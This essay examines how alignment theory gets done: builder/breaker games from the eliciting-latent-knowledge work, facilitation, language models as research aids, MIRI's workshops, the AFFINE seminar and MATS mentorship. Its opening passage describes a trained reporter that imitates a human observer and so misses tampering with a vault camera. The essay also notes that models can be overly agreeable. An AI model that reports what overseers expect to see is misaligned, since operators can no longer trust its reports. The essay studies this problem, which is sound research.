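In the next round, the builder has a human operate the vault and try to fool other humans. The operator knows what she did, so she labels the data. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses and she exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will see nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates the observer will get the answer wrong in training. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a human who checks all 100. It does as well in training as the honest reporter, but it will still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

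The builder next proposes that AI assistants teach the humans the physics they are missing. The breaker replies that training a network may take far fewer resources to acquire knowledge than any process humans can follow, so it might never be practical for the humans to catch up. After one more round, the players arrive at what they call ontology identification, which is the problem of matching the concepts in an AI system's model of the world to the concepts people use.

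To win, the breaker must show that the reporter gave a plainly wrong answer to a question it understood, and that the system knew better. Borderline cases don't count. But one plausible failure is enough to defeat a proposal, even if it is unlikely. Christiano and colleagues chose this worst-case standard because they feared that methods suited to human-level AI could fail soon after AI passed that level, before anyone could replace them. The standard also speeds up the work, because the players can use very simple imaginary cases instead of waiting for experiments.

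Neither player has to be precise at first. The builder can propose a rough idea that covers many possible training methods, and the breaker tries to defeat all of them together. The builder adds details only if the breaker can't. Both must be able to give more detail if challenged, as a mathematician may leave a proof informal if she is confident she could write it out in full. If a counterexample fails when the breaker tries to make it precise, that is a sign that the players have trusted their intuitions too far.

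One person can both propose ideas and look for flaws in them. Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) describes his work as alternating between thinking of an algorithm and a story about how it fails. He catches some of his own bad stories this way. In one, an AI system simulated the physical world in detail, including the computer it was running on. He realised that this was impossible, but then found that a more realistic version of the story caused the same problem.

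Christiano can manage without a second player, but one is useful mainly because she has no stake in the proposal. In a comment, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, recalled that people had raised a serious objection to iterated amplification, one of Christiano's approaches, early on, probably around 2016. Christiano replied that he had probably always been able to tell some story about how it might fail, but that until mid-2017 he had thought something like it might work without too many big changes. He may have been right to continue, since a promising idea can survive a good deal of repair. But the game has no rule for when to give up on a proposal, whether it is played alone or with a partner.

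Another commenter asked what makes a failure story plausible, since the whole method depends on it. Christiano answered that plausibility is a matter of degree and that he saw no need for a firm line. In his reply to Shah, he said he treats a story as plausible until somebody shows that it isn't. This standard is easy for the breaker to meet, and a theorist who thinks every proposal fails somewhere could use it to reject them all.

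### When to facilitate and when to attack

The two methods suit different stages of an idea. A breaker needs a proposal definite enough to fail. If she attacks the hunch about recognisable mistakes on the day the theorist first mentions it, she will have to guess what he means, and she will probably refute her own guess. A facilitator is the wrong partner for someone who has a clear proposal with a fatal flaw, because the rules would stop her from pointing out the flaw even if she saw it.

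A reasonable time to switch is when the second person can state the idea in her own words and the theorist has no corrections. The last step of Wentworth's exercise is already close to an attack, because the pair look for cases that the mathematics gets wrong. But the theorist still has to find those cases himself, and by then he has a formal statement to repair.

Looking for attacks can also help produce a definition. Christiano points out that early cryptographers told stories about how somebody might learn something about a secret. These stories gradually turned into definitions such as semantic security, which roughly requires that seeing an encrypted message gives an attacker no useful help in working out anything about its contents. People could write that definition only after they had seen many ways for secrets to leak.

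ARC's later research seems to have taken a similar course. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that a newer idea, the Matching Sampling Principle, led to many concrete technical problems, and that working on them clarified the larger picture. In another account on ARC's website, a researcher who first interned there in 2022 describes the theoretical progress of 2025 as the fastest he had seen. These are the researchers' own assessments, and neither researcher says how much of the progress was due to the builder/breaker method. *Eliciting latent knowledge* had expressed hope for significant progress by the end of 2022.

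The most interesting testimony for builder/breaker comes from Wentworth, who did not help invent it. He wrote that Christiano reached ontology identification within months of adopting the method, after years on approaches that Wentworth considered dead ends. He added that he and Scott Garrabrant had arrived at essentially the same problem by very different routes. Soares saw little synergy between these people's programmes, and he may still be right, since two theorists can agree that a problem is central without finding each other's attempts on it useful. But if Wentworth is right, a theorist who regularly faces a breaker could get to the central problem much sooner, wherever she started.

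Both methods are easier to describe than to carry out. A newcomer can learn the rules of builder/breaker in ten minutes and still not know what to build. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, a later guide, says that ARC's two texts give the basic loop of theoretical research but little detail about its steps.

### Pairs that last, and what they cost

Few pairs in alignment theory have stayed together for years. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, the well-matched pair in Soares's argument, published a long mathematical series on infra-Bayesianism in 2020. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how an agent should learn and act when the world is too complicated for any of its hypotheses to be exactly right. Their partnership does not fit Wentworth's model very well, because Appel is a mathematician who contributes theory of his own and is more of a second theorist than a facilitator.

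Wentworth himself now works with David Lorell. In what appears to be his 2026 reply to the LessWrong question *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, he writes about "our" experience and "our" coding work, and mentions that "David" tries to hand something to a language model at least once a day when they are working. They seem to share their problems daily, though it's unclear from the reply which of them has the ideas and which draws them out.

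We can learn little from pairs like these about what would happen if other theorists found partners, because the pairs that lasted were well suited to each other and those that broke up after a month left no record. Pairing up also loses the field a research direction if the second person could have led one herself.

The earlier calculation about dead ends gave each direction a 10 per cent chance of success. At those odds, two theorists working on separate directions have a 19 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. A pair working on a single direction must therefore raise its chance from 10 to 19 per cent to do as well, which is a large improvement to expect from good questions.

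Facilitation is much easier to justify when one facilitator helps several people. Six people pursuing separate directions, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, have a 47 per cent chance of at least one success. If one of them gives up her own direction and spends a day a week helping each of the other five, the group breaks even when her help raises each theorist's chance to just under 12 per cent. If she was never going to lead a direction, because her talent is for listening and writing, the only cost to the field is her salary. Wentworth wanted this kind of person as a distillitator. The best case for pairs is therefore a case for pairing theorists with people who are good in a supporting role. It gives able theorists much less reason to pair with each other.

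### Language models in the second seat

A language model is available at any hour and has no research direction of its own to give up. In March 2026, someone asked on LessWrong whether anybody was using one for theoretical alignment work. They hoped that models might look for insights and explain them to skilled humans, rather than just prove theorems.

The reply that seems to be Wentworth's was discouraging. He and Lorell found that models worked best as "Google Search Plus Plus", for finding known facts relevant to a problem. Occasionally a model could combine a few such facts to complete a proof that was conceptually simple but technically dense. Very often it could write useful code. For anything new, models were almost always useless because they strung together words that sounded relevant but made no sense.

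Models have improved since then, and later comments in the same discussion address this. Somebody asked whether Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol were any different, saying he had noticed no significant change but had grown lazy about testing. One answer, apparently Lorell's, was that it was too early to tell. He was still testing both, but said they were definitely better at the things earlier models had already done fairly well. According to another reply, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had sped up the pair's coding dramatically even before Fable. It could quickly run simple empirical tests, but it had "mediocre taste", and the writer would not have trusted it to write research code unsupervised. Otherwise, he still used models mostly for search.

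A more recent example is *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), by a MATS fellow whose mentor was Richard Ngo. It treats a person at different times as separate players to explain why people fail to trust their future selves. The fellow used Anthropic's Opus 5.5 extensively to find and understand existing work and to draft some of the mathematics, then reviewed and substantially rewrote the mathematics and wrote the prose unaided. An earlier post, *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, apparently by the same fellow, says that Ngo contributed significantly to the ideas, but the fellow does not give the model similar credit.

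The 2026 post left open how to define a player's coherence over time. The fellow expected more coherent players to have fewer stable outcomes, or equilibria, available to them. Some poor equilibria do disappear if a player can revise her whole plan, and not only her move at a single moment. But subgame perfection, the strictest standard equilibrium, leaves fewer still, and it does so by assuming that a player will never carry out a threat that would hurt her when the time came. Such a player can't rely on her future self to keep her word, which looks like less coherence. The number of equilibria is therefore a poor guide to coherence. The post offers a tentative definition of a related concept, which the fellow believes to be original.

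The fellow may not have asked Opus 5.5 for help with this, so the case doesn't show that a model couldn't have given it. Wentworth and Lorell report using models for search, proof and code, but not as facilitators. A theorist could easily try instructing a model to ask for examples, restate what it has been told and suggest nothing.

Working with a model carries two risks. The first is that models readily supply a fluent version of whatever the user seems to mean, and for a half-formed idea this is the kind of replacement Wentworth warns against. The second is that models may agree too easily. A good facilitator keeps objecting that an example is too vague, but an overly agreeable model will accept it and move on. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* describes a growing number of people who wrongly believed they had made a scientific discovery with a model's help.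 Its author thinks that far more people have fooled themselves this way than have made real breakthroughs, and advises everyone, even those who feel sure, to run some checks. Alignment theorists have more reason than most to take that advice, because there may be no decisive check for a new definition.

A model looks safer as a breaker. Suppose it produces 20 stories about how a proposal might fail, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being sound. The chance that at least one is sound is 64 per cent. At ten minutes each, the theorist can check them all in a little over three hours, and the bad ones do no lasting harm, whereas a bad theory that she believes could waste a year of her work. The advantage depends on her being able to tell a sound failure story from a bad one, so it is greatest for proposals that are already fairly precise.

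### Proving a claim and helping to state one

Even if models become very good at proof, they will help most with questions that somebody has already stated. Given a set of axioms and a formula, a proof checker can confirm that a model's proof is correct, so nobody has to trust the model. This would have helped with the successor problem once the theorists had written it in terms of T and □φ. They would still have had to decide for themselves whether to keep proof as the standard of trust or drop it, as Demski later did.

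The mathematician Terence Tao has a related worry about his field. According to the notes on his *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) in *llm research*, he argues that proving theorems, solving problems, understanding the world and building a community normally go together, but that AI can advance one of these goals at the expense of the others. For example, a vast number of proofs that nobody reads would solve many problems without helping the mathematical community.

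In alignment theory the loss could be greater, because a theorem about trust is only useful if its definition of trust is right. A model could still help to test the definition, for example by deriving 50 consequences of it in an afternoon. The theorist may find one that is obviously false of trust and change the definition. But to recognise it as false, she has to compare it with an intuition that she has not managed to write down. A human facilitator could help by asking what the consequence would look like in a concrete case.

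## The case for short workshops and retreats

For a few days or weeks, a workshop keeps a larger group on one subject all day, whereas a pair can think together for years. MIRI held 27 workshops between 2012 and 2018, and the first is still the best argument for the format.

### A week of refutations

From November 11 to 18, 2012, four people met in Berkeley to work on the Löbian obstacle, which stops an agent from trusting a successor that reasons as it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky came from MIRI, Paul Christiano from UC Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász from Google. Christiano arrived with the idea that a system might hold consistent probabilities about its own probabilities, and that a fixed-point theorem might prove this was possible. The group spent the week refuting one version after another. A version that looked workable came a day after the workshop was supposed to end.

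That account comes from one of the four. MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth*, which introduces a talk Christiano later gave at Harvard, similarly credits him with the idea and a series of workshops with developing it.

The idea was a way around Alfred Tarski's theorem, published in 1936, that no language rich enough for arithmetic can define its own truth. If such a language could, so that "φ is true" held exactly when φ did, somebody could write a sentence G that amounts to "G is not true". G would then be true exactly when it was not true, which is a contradiction.

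In their draft paper, the four described logicians' two usual responses. One is to use a stack of languages, each of which defines truth for the language below. The other is to accept that some sentences are undefined, meaning neither true nor false. According to the excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), the second response leaves the language with no way to test which sentences are undefined and no limit on how many there are. Many of the sentences a system would need to reason about itself are undefined too.

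The workshop's answer was to give up on truth and settle for probability. Let P(φ) be the probability the system gives to φ. The system can also have beliefs about P, and the four wanted those beliefs to obey a rule for all numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

In words, if the system's probability for a sentence lies strictly between two bounds, the system is certain that it does.

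Suppose a sentence G amounts to "the probability of G is below one half". If P(G) were 0.3, the system would assign probability 1 to P(G) lying between 0.2 and 0.4, and therefore to G, so P(G) would have to be 1. If P(G) were 0.8, the system would assign probability 1 to G being false, so P(G) would have to be 0. Only P(G) = 0.5 avoids a contradiction. The system then assigns probability 1 to P(G) lying between 0.499 and 0.501, or between any closer bounds on either side of one half, but only probability 0.5 to P(G) being below one half. It avoids the paradox because it can pin down its own probabilities as precisely as it likes, but not exactly.

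Satisfying the rule for one sentence is easy, but it was hard to show that a single P could satisfy it for every sentence at once. Roughly, the proof matches each candidate for P with the assignments that would describe it correctly. A fixed point is a P that is matched with itself, so it describes itself correctly.

### What the result left open

A fixed-point theorem proves that a suitable P exists but does not show how to compute it, so nobody could build a reasoner from the proof. The group also had not solved the problem they had met to work on. MIRI wrote that the results suggested a similar way around Löb's theorem, but that nobody had explored it yet.

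The same announcement claimed that the framework also gave a new kind of set theory, in which any property defines a set. But the participant who described the week called this part "whispers", at an even earlier stage than the rest, and said it could easily come to nothing.

A computable method took almost four more years. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presented an algorithm that can also assign probabilities to claims about its own probabilities. MIRI does not list the paper as a workshop result, although all five authors had attended a workshop in Berkeley the month before. The 2012 meeting showed that assigning such probabilities was possible, but most of the work of making this usable happened elsewhere.

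### From four people to forty newcomers

The second workshop, in April 2013, lasted three weeks. MIRI planned to bring in eight more people for the first nine days and then continue with the original four for another thirteen. This gave more people a chance to contribute while keeping most of the time for the group that had already worked together.

One of the results was a paper about programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's code. Consider a program that cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Suppose two copies play each other, and let φ be the statement that both cooperate. If they could prove φ, they would cooperate, so they can prove □φ → φ, where □φ means that φ is provable. Löb's theorem, the same theorem that stops an agent from trusting its successor, then implies that they can prove φ, so both cooperate.

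The table below covers the 19 workshops closest to alignment theory and leaves out eight on machine learning and broader AI safety. It is based on MIRI's *Research Workshops*, which lists dates, participants and results. One version of the list repeats the July 2013 names under April 2013, but the announcement from the time confirms the twelve April names. The fourth column shows how many participants had been to an earlier MIRI workshop, counted from the lists except where MIRI gives its own description.

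| Workshop | Days | People | Returning | Reported output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2012 | 8 | 4 | none (first workshop) | Probabilistic way round Tarski's theorem |
| Apr 2013 | 22 | 12 | 4 | Prisoner's Dilemma paper; better reflection rule; progress on the Löbian obstacle |
| Jul 2013 | 7 | 8 | 5 | Proof of a limit on learning mathematical facts from examples |
| Sep 2013 | 7 | 11 | 3 | Toy problems and some progress in decision theory |
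| Nov 2013, Oxford | 7 | 11 | 5 | Results taken further in December |
| Dec 2013 | 7 | 13 | 7 | Seven short reports |
| May 2014 | 9 | 9 | 9 | At least one technical report |
| May–Aug 2015, six workshops | 3 each | 9–11 each | 4–5 each | New projects, described in online posts |
| Apr 2016 | 3 | 8 | 5 | Topics only |
| Aug 2016 | 3 | 9 | all, according to MIRI | Topics only |
| Nov 2016 | 3 | 13 | most, according to MIRI | Topics only |
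| Mar 2017 | 2 | 11 | 4 | Introduction to research agendas |
| Nov 2017 | 2 | 10 | 10 | Comparison of MIRI's and Christiano's research |
| Jul 2018 | 3 | 13 | 3 | Discussion among research interns |

MIRI changed the purpose of its workshops as well as their schedule. In 2015 it used six three-day workshops to introduce outsiders to decision theory, reasoning about uncertain mathematics, and the problem of trusting a more capable successor. Four MIRI researchers attended all six, along with 40 other people, 35 of whom were new. In August 2016 it returned to the format it had used in May 2014, a small group of veterans.

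### Getting the results on paper

A result that only eight people know can't help anyone else until they share it. In July 2013, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved a surprising limit on learning mathematics from examples, but MIRI didn't release their report until December 2014, about 17 months later.

The result concerns two kinds of statement. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is an example of the first. You can check it one number at a time, and it seems reasonable for a reasoner to become more confident with each success, approaching certainty if the conjecture is true. The twin prime conjecture, that however far you go there is another pair of primes that differ by two, is an example of the second. Checking up to any given point can't refute it, because the next pair may always be further on. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report*,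 a reasoner that approaches certainty about every true statement of the first kind, and meets some plausible coherence conditions, must end up giving arbitrarily low probabilities to some short, true statements of the second kind.

Another theorist would want to know this before designing a reasoner. Demski had discussed it briefly in a blog post, but other theorists had to wait more than a year for the full argument.

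Benya Fallenstein's *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (2013) explained that earlier results had been slow to appear even as drafts. In December 2013, MIRI tried to fix this by having participants write up their results during the workshop and in the days immediately afterwards, while the results were still fresh. They produced seven reports. Three were by Fallenstein, including one about an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next consistent. With such a sequence, the Löbian obstacle would still force each successor of an agent to reason from weaker axioms, but the successors would never run out of theories to use.

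The speed had a drawback. One report concerned a method of Demski's, which builds up a set of beliefs by drawing sentences at random, with shorter ones tending to come up earlier, and keeping those that are consistent with what it already has. Christiano had pointed out that the method goes wrong if you learn that a property holds for exactly 90 per cent of the numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰, then ask about one particular number with a short description. It gives a probability of roughly 50 per cent instead of 90, because it tends to settle the simple cases by something like a coin toss and reach 90 per cent overall through the complicated ones.

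A reader of the post thought the report had made a mistake, and gave a smaller example in which exactly one of three statements, a, b and c, is true. By symmetry, each should have a probability of one third. The report's procedure in effect tossed a coin to decide a and, if a was false, tossed another to decide b, so a got a probability of one half while b and c got a quarter each.

The report's author, Jeremy Hahn, apologised and said he could believe there was an error, given how rushed he had been. He then gave an example with the same imbalance but without the error. Let q be the sentence "exactly one of a, b and c is true", and suppose the method draws a first and q second. Whether a is true or false, q then comes out true half the time, so a is true in half of the runs where q is true. In the other half, either b or c must be true, so each is true in a quarter of the runs where q is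 true. The imbalance comes from the order in which the method draws sentences, which was Christiano's real worry.

One reader found this explanation surprisingly clarifying, though he still wasn't sure how much the problem mattered. Another noticed that Yudkowsky's report relied on an unstated assumption, and Fallenstein agreed. Outsiders repaired or clarified two of the seven reports. A careful paper in 2015 might have contained fewer errors, but finding anyone who could point them out would have taken much longer.

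### Why a week together might help

The 2012 workshop suggests how short meetings produce results. Someone prepares an idea beforehand, people with the same background refute it quickly, and nobody has other work that week.

The speed could matter a great deal. Suppose a group of four needs half a day to refute one version of an idea and think of another. Working together full-time, they can get through 16 versions in eight days. If they can only meet one afternoon a week, the same 16 versions take about four months, and they spend part of each afternoon remembering where they left off.

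This kind of workshop only works if the group can refute a proposal within hours. Christiano's idea was already mathematical, so the group could find a contradiction in a version of it in a morning. If the group starts with a vague hunch about what trust means, it may spend the week arguing about what the hunch is. The builder/breaker method has the same weakness, since it also needs a proposal definite enough to refute.

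The documented results from 2013 fit the first part of the explanation. The Prisoner's Dilemma paper improved on earlier work by Patrick LaVictoire, who was at the workshop. The July theorem followed from existing research by Demski, who was also at the workshop where it was proved. In April, the group also improved an approach to the Löbian obstacle that Fallenstein had brought. The September workshop, by contrast, had a broad subject, decision theory, and only three of its 11 participants were returning. The group spent some of the time brainstorming for well-posed problems and ended with toy problems and some progress on one existing theory.

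That contrast is easy to overstate. MIRI's list still describes the July theorem as being written up, years after the report came out, so evidently nobody updated the entries. The same description of the September results is therefore not a sign that nothing came of them. Almost every theorist also brings some idea to a workshop, so a prepared idea will usually be behind a success, but also behind many failures that nobody recorded.

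The August 2016 workshop is a better test of whether shared background helps. All nine participants were veterans, and they concentrated on decision theory and logical counterfactuals, which are questions about what would follow if a mathematically false statement were true. The "5-and-10 problem" shows the difficulty. An agent can take either $5 or $10, and reasons by proving things about its own action. If it proves "if I take the $10, I get nothing", it takes the $5. The statement is then true, but only because the agent never takes the $10. Fallenstein had written about this problem in December 2013, and three of the six introductory workshops in 2015 were on decision theory. MIRI reports no result from the August meeting, so shared background and intense work were not enough to supply the missing idea.

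A simpler explanation for the early successes is that the workshops brought in outsiders. In 2012, only one of the four participants worked for MIRI. The other three were able people with jobs or studies elsewhere, and MIRI might not have had a week of their time without the workshop. By August 2016, seven of the nine participants were on MIRI's staff and could talk to each other on any working day. A workshop adds much less to a group that already shares an office, even if its members work just as hard.

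Most participants also did important work between meetings. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) says that several of the December results built on the July and November workshops, and on research that Christiano, Fallenstein and others did in between. Christiano had his idea before he arrived in 2012, and MIRI did not publish a draft of the resulting paper until the following March, so the eight days look more productive if you leave out the work done before and after them.

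### What counts as a success

A critic of MIRI made a more basic objection, that it is easy to prove new theorems about something you have just invented because nobody else has tried. He compared the research on programs that reason about each other's proofs to his school hobby of making up mathematical objects and studying their properties. If he is right, seven reports in a week might be very little evidence of progress on alignment.

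This is a fair warning against counting reports, but it applies less to the 2012 result. Logicians had known about Tarski's theorem for over 75 years and had written a large literature on ways to deal with it. A new way around it would interest them even if it had no use in AI.

Outside reviews can help assess later work too. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, a Cambridge researcher, attended the Oxford workshop in 2013 and published a paper together in 2015. A reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Consolidated public reviews* thought the paper described the first system, within a general-purpose logic checked by computer, that could support arbitrarily many levels of reasoning about programs that check proofs about other programs. The reviewer called this a new and appealing capability that was not trivial to build. Nobody has said that the two met or started the project in Oxford, but if they did,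 the workshop's most useful result took two years to appear.

The introductory workshops of 2015 make more sense as a way to find people. At least ten of the 40 outsiders came to a later MIRI workshop. One of them was Scott Garrabrant, then at UCLA, who had joined MIRI by the following summer and became the first author of *Logical Induction*. Vanessa Kosoy attended another workshop. Alex Appel, who later developed infra-Bayesianism with her, came to a similar introduction in March 2017, and the theory might not exist without these workshops.

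MIRI chose promising people, so some of them would probably have entered the field anyway. But a workshop can be worthwhile even if it recruits very few people. A three-day workshop with 11 people takes 33 person-days, about a month and a half of one person's working time. If even one theorist stays in the field for ten years because of the workshop, she contributes many times that amount of work.

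Local groups could get a similar benefit more cheaply. Volunteers organised small workshops, called *MIRIx*, in their own cities. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014) followed one of these. Quinn Maurmann, apparently its author, had first read the paper from the 2012 workshop more than a year earlier, and returned to it to try to prove a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem, which was close to the question MIRI had left open. Maurmann attended one of the introductory workshops the following May.

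### AFFINE: a month without results

A newer retreat, the AFFINE seminar, was designed not to produce theorems. It brought 30 participants to a chateau at Hostačov, in the Czech countryside, from April 28 to May 28, 2026. Mateusz Bagiński, an agent foundations researcher, created the seminar and ran it with a small team. The mentors included Demski, Kosoy and Linda Linsefors, who had all attended MIRI workshops years before.

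AFFINE's organisers share Benson-Tilsen's worry that researchers drift towards problems that are easy to explain, and they blame funders and training programmes that want results within months. In *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), they told funders they did not expect promising new research during the programme. They wanted participants to understand the existing ideas well enough to question them.

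The organisers asked for $179,520 to prepare and run the month, and a private funder covered it. That is about $6,000 for each of the 30 participants, or a little under $200 a day. These figures are based on the budget, as the organisers have not published what they spent. They also sought up to about $1.6 million to support around ten participants for another 11 months. So many people applied that Bagiński and Roberts, in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*, invited others to join remotely.

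The original plan was to mix people in small groups for the first week, then let them settle into stable groups of three to five. Linsefors, who has organised several AI safety programmes, thought stable groups were a mistake, and plex, one of the organisers, agreed that they would probably want something looser. plex thought stable groups are best for people trying to extend what is known, because they need to understand each other deeply, while people who are mainly learning do better if they keep changing partners, since each new partner can teach them something different. The distinction also fits MIRI's decision in April 2013 to send eight people home and keep four.

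The organisers settled on four days a week of talks and workshops, with two more for activities the participants proposed. They published a sketch of a typical day, combining several people's experiences. After breakfast, participants talk in the common room. They hear a talk on problems with expected utility theory, then a remote one by Demski on how a measure can stop tracking what it is supposed to measure. Someone who doesn't understand a question uses an app to find a person willing to explain the topic. Before dinner, there is volleyball and a private meeting with a mentor. In the evening, an argument at a whiteboard replaces the planned reading.

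Good mentors are scarce, so the plan centred on the app, where participants marked topics they could teach. They learned mostly from each other. The organisers also thought that explaining an idea forces people to reorganise it in their own minds.

### The pull towards visible results

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had mentored Bagiński, supported the seminar but thought that expecting participants to present what they had learned to each other might create a pressure to "publish or perish". He suggested giving full credit to someone who presented a basic question, described how she had kept looking at it, and explained why the obvious answers didn't satisfy her. The organisers replied that presentations would normally be about existing ideas, so nobody would need a new result.

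Participants still felt pressure to produce output. The organisers write in *AFFINE a retrospective* that it isn't enough to tell people they won't be judged on output, because they don't believe it and try to work out what the organisers secretly want. According to one participant, the organisers held a compulsory meeting halfway through the month and told everyone that they were putting far too much effort into work that was easy to show and should stop. The participant was deeply impressed and had never heard of another event doing this.

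The organisers say that it finally helped to state the goal directly. They told participants that they were there for ambitious theory, not for anything they could make much headway on in a month. As evidence that this worked, they report that people filled whiteboards instead of writing papers. They admit that they can't measure whether participants thought more freely, and the full whiteboards may only show that people had learned what the organisers wanted to see.

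Participants gave the seminar an average of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment. A month later, they were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people they had met there. The participant who praised the compulsory meeting called the seminar the best AI safety event they had attended. Another valued having time to wander through ideas, whereas most events last a day or a weekend.

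These ratings show that people enjoyed the month and thought it had changed them. But the participants had chosen to spend a month at a chateau thinking about alignment, and no similar group of people who didn't attend was surveyed for comparison. The number of lasting contacts is more informative than the ratings because it describes something participants did afterwards. An even more useful measure would be how many participants, a year later, are working on a question they couldn't have stated before they came.

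For the next seminar, the organisers want to explain its purpose from the start and begin with the hardest problems. They would give each participant a regular mentor and teach some research methods, including builder/breaker. They also want fewer scheduled activities and more time around whiteboards, which conflicts slightly with teaching methods because each workshop takes an afternoon away from unplanned conversation.

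Richard Ngo, one of the mentors, thought that trying to persuade people that alignment was hard often did harm, because it put them in a poor state of mind for thinking of promising directions. He would rather they left with a sense of why the problem was interesting. A curriculum that opens with the hardest problems could discourage people or interest them, depending on who teaches it.

Several participants in the theory seminar wanted to work in policy or public communication, which the organisers at first saw as a flaw. Those participants later said the seminar had been much more useful to them than events about governance, and the organisers now plan to invite such people on purpose. Inviting them may be good for policy, but it makes the seminar harder to judge as a way of doing theory.

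The organisers have planned a second seminar for January and intend to study MIRI's workshops beforehand. They still want to add a longer fellowship, which Benson-Tilsen had urged funders to pay for from the beginning. He thought it probably takes several years to learn how to approach the alignment problem, and that much of what people gained in a month might be wasted if they then had nowhere to continue.

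## The case for cohorts with mentors

A month at a seminar such as AFFINE can give a newcomer a problem to think about and people to discuss it with. To keep working on it, she usually needs an income and someone more experienced to read her drafts. A mentored cohort provides both for a fixed term.

MATS made its case for this arrangement in a report on its winter 2023–24 cohort, which the EA Forum Team summarised. The organisers think their main constraint is a shortage of mentors' time. A theorist who wants an assistant would normally have to find applicants, test them and raise money for their support. MATS does most of this and also arranges housing and an office, so the theorist can concentrate on supervising. She gets help with her research, and the newcomer learns things that would be hard to pick up elsewhere.

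MATS supports mentors with very different agendas, hoping that some will be useful even if others fail. Soares also thought the field should try many directions, but he expected able newcomers to start their own, whereas MATS usually has them begin on a mentor's agenda. MATS lets mentors set their own tests for applicants to reduce the risk of a bad match. That winter it accepted 15 per cent of 429 applicants, but the rate for individual mentors ranged from 2.6 to 33 per cent.

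### How the fellowship works for a theorist

For the autumn 2026 programme, MATS asked applicants to fill in a general form and choose one or more tracks, such as theory. Those who passed this stage applied to particular streams, each led by one or more mentors, and took tests for their track. After a central review, some streams set further tests and held interviews before making offers.

The theory track covers agent foundations, formal models of trust, the mathematical side of interpretability, and AI welfare. It is meant for people willing to work on problems "where the right formalization is itself part of the work". Applicants don't need a mathematics degree, but they must show they can do hard formal work, ideally with written work that the reviewers can read.

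That preference could count against some good theorists. Wentworth found that a promising theorist may have nothing to show except a confusing conversation, and MATS has too many applicants to talk at length with each. According to an unsigned analysis of MATS admissions, about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, and about 120 received offers. A language model screened out the clearly unsuitable applicants and then graded the rest. MATS said in its winter report that it would rather risk rejecting a strong applicant than admit a weak one. This makes sense if mentors' time is scarce, but it disadvantages people who explain themselves badly.

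Once the programme starts, MATS tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps them plan and get past obstacles. They usually work in a shared office in Berkeley or London. Traditionally, they submit a research plan about halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end. Theory fellows must also finish with something concrete, but a conceptual write-up is acceptable, so a fellow who has only stated a question better can still meet the requirement.

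A theorist in a mentored cohort spends nearly all her time working alone or with people who are also new. MATS expected its summer fellows to work 40 hours a week, which is 400 hours over ten weeks. Meeting a mentor for one hour a week would take up ten of those hours, or 2.5 per cent.

### Choosing a topic with Ngo or Demski

MATS lets mentors decide how much freedom to give fellows. Richard Ngo lets his fellows work on nearly anything, as long as they aim for a clear conceptual understanding of something interesting (*Richard Ngo*, his page for applicants). He requires no particular qualifications and offers one to two hours of individual meetings a week.

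One of the recent projects he lists extends Löbian cooperation to probabilities. In the original version, from MIRI's 2013 workshop, a program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, and Löb's theorem guarantees that two copies cooperate. Suppose instead that a program cooperates whenever it assigns at least 90 per cent probability to its opponent cooperating. Two copies could both assign a high probability and cooperate, or both assign a low one and defect, and their predictions would be correct either way. The fellow needs a replacement for Löb's theorem that rules out mutual defection.

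Another project treats a person's past, present and future selves as players in a game, and a third applies ideas about natural selection to circuits in neural networks. All three involve several agents or parts that compete and cooperate, which is Ngo's subject. He tells applicants that he can help more effectively with topics close to his research, so even fellows who can choose any topic have a good reason to stay near it.

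*Abram Demski*, the equivalent page, describes a narrower choice. Demski mainly researches how one agent can justifiably trust another, starting with the case of an agent trusting itself. He tells fellows where this work stands, asks what interests them and tries to settle on a topic by the second week. By default, each fellow meets him alone for an hour a week, and the group meets for another two hours, sometimes with outside collaborators.

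Fellows need to know some probability and expected utility theory and be able to read and write proofs. Demski would also like them to know updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation. He thinks an applicant's suitability is roughly their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill, so someone with nine out of ten in one and one in the other scores 9, while someone with five in both scores 25.

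Over ten weeks, a fellow working with Demski spends about 30 hours in meetings with him, including group sessions, compared with 10 to 20 hours for a fellow working with Ngo. Demski's fellow also starts on a problem he has thought about for years, so he can often tell her which approaches have failed. A fellow who looks for her own question may still be looking in week six, with a month left to work on it. But if she finds a good one, she has done the part of theory that is hardest to teach, and she will probably have a much better idea of what to do after the mentorship ends.

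### What the winter 2023–24 fellows reported

MATS evaluated that winter's cohort of 63 mainly by asking fellows and mentors for ratings. According to the EA Forum Team's summary, fellows rated their mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 38 per cent called it the most valuable part of the programme. In the full report, fellows estimated that their research taste had improved by an average of 1.35 points out of 10, and their breadth of knowledge by 1.93. The median fellow found five possible collaborators.

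Ratings like these are most useful for comparing parts of the same programme. Breadth plausibly improved more than taste, for instance, since a few months of talks and conversations can teach you the outlines of many agendas. The ratings can't show how much of the improvement was due to MATS. Of the fellows, 24 per cent said they would otherwise probably have done independent alignment research without a mentor that winter, and they might have improved that way too. It would help to follow the applicants MATS narrowly turned down, whom it described as generally quite talented.

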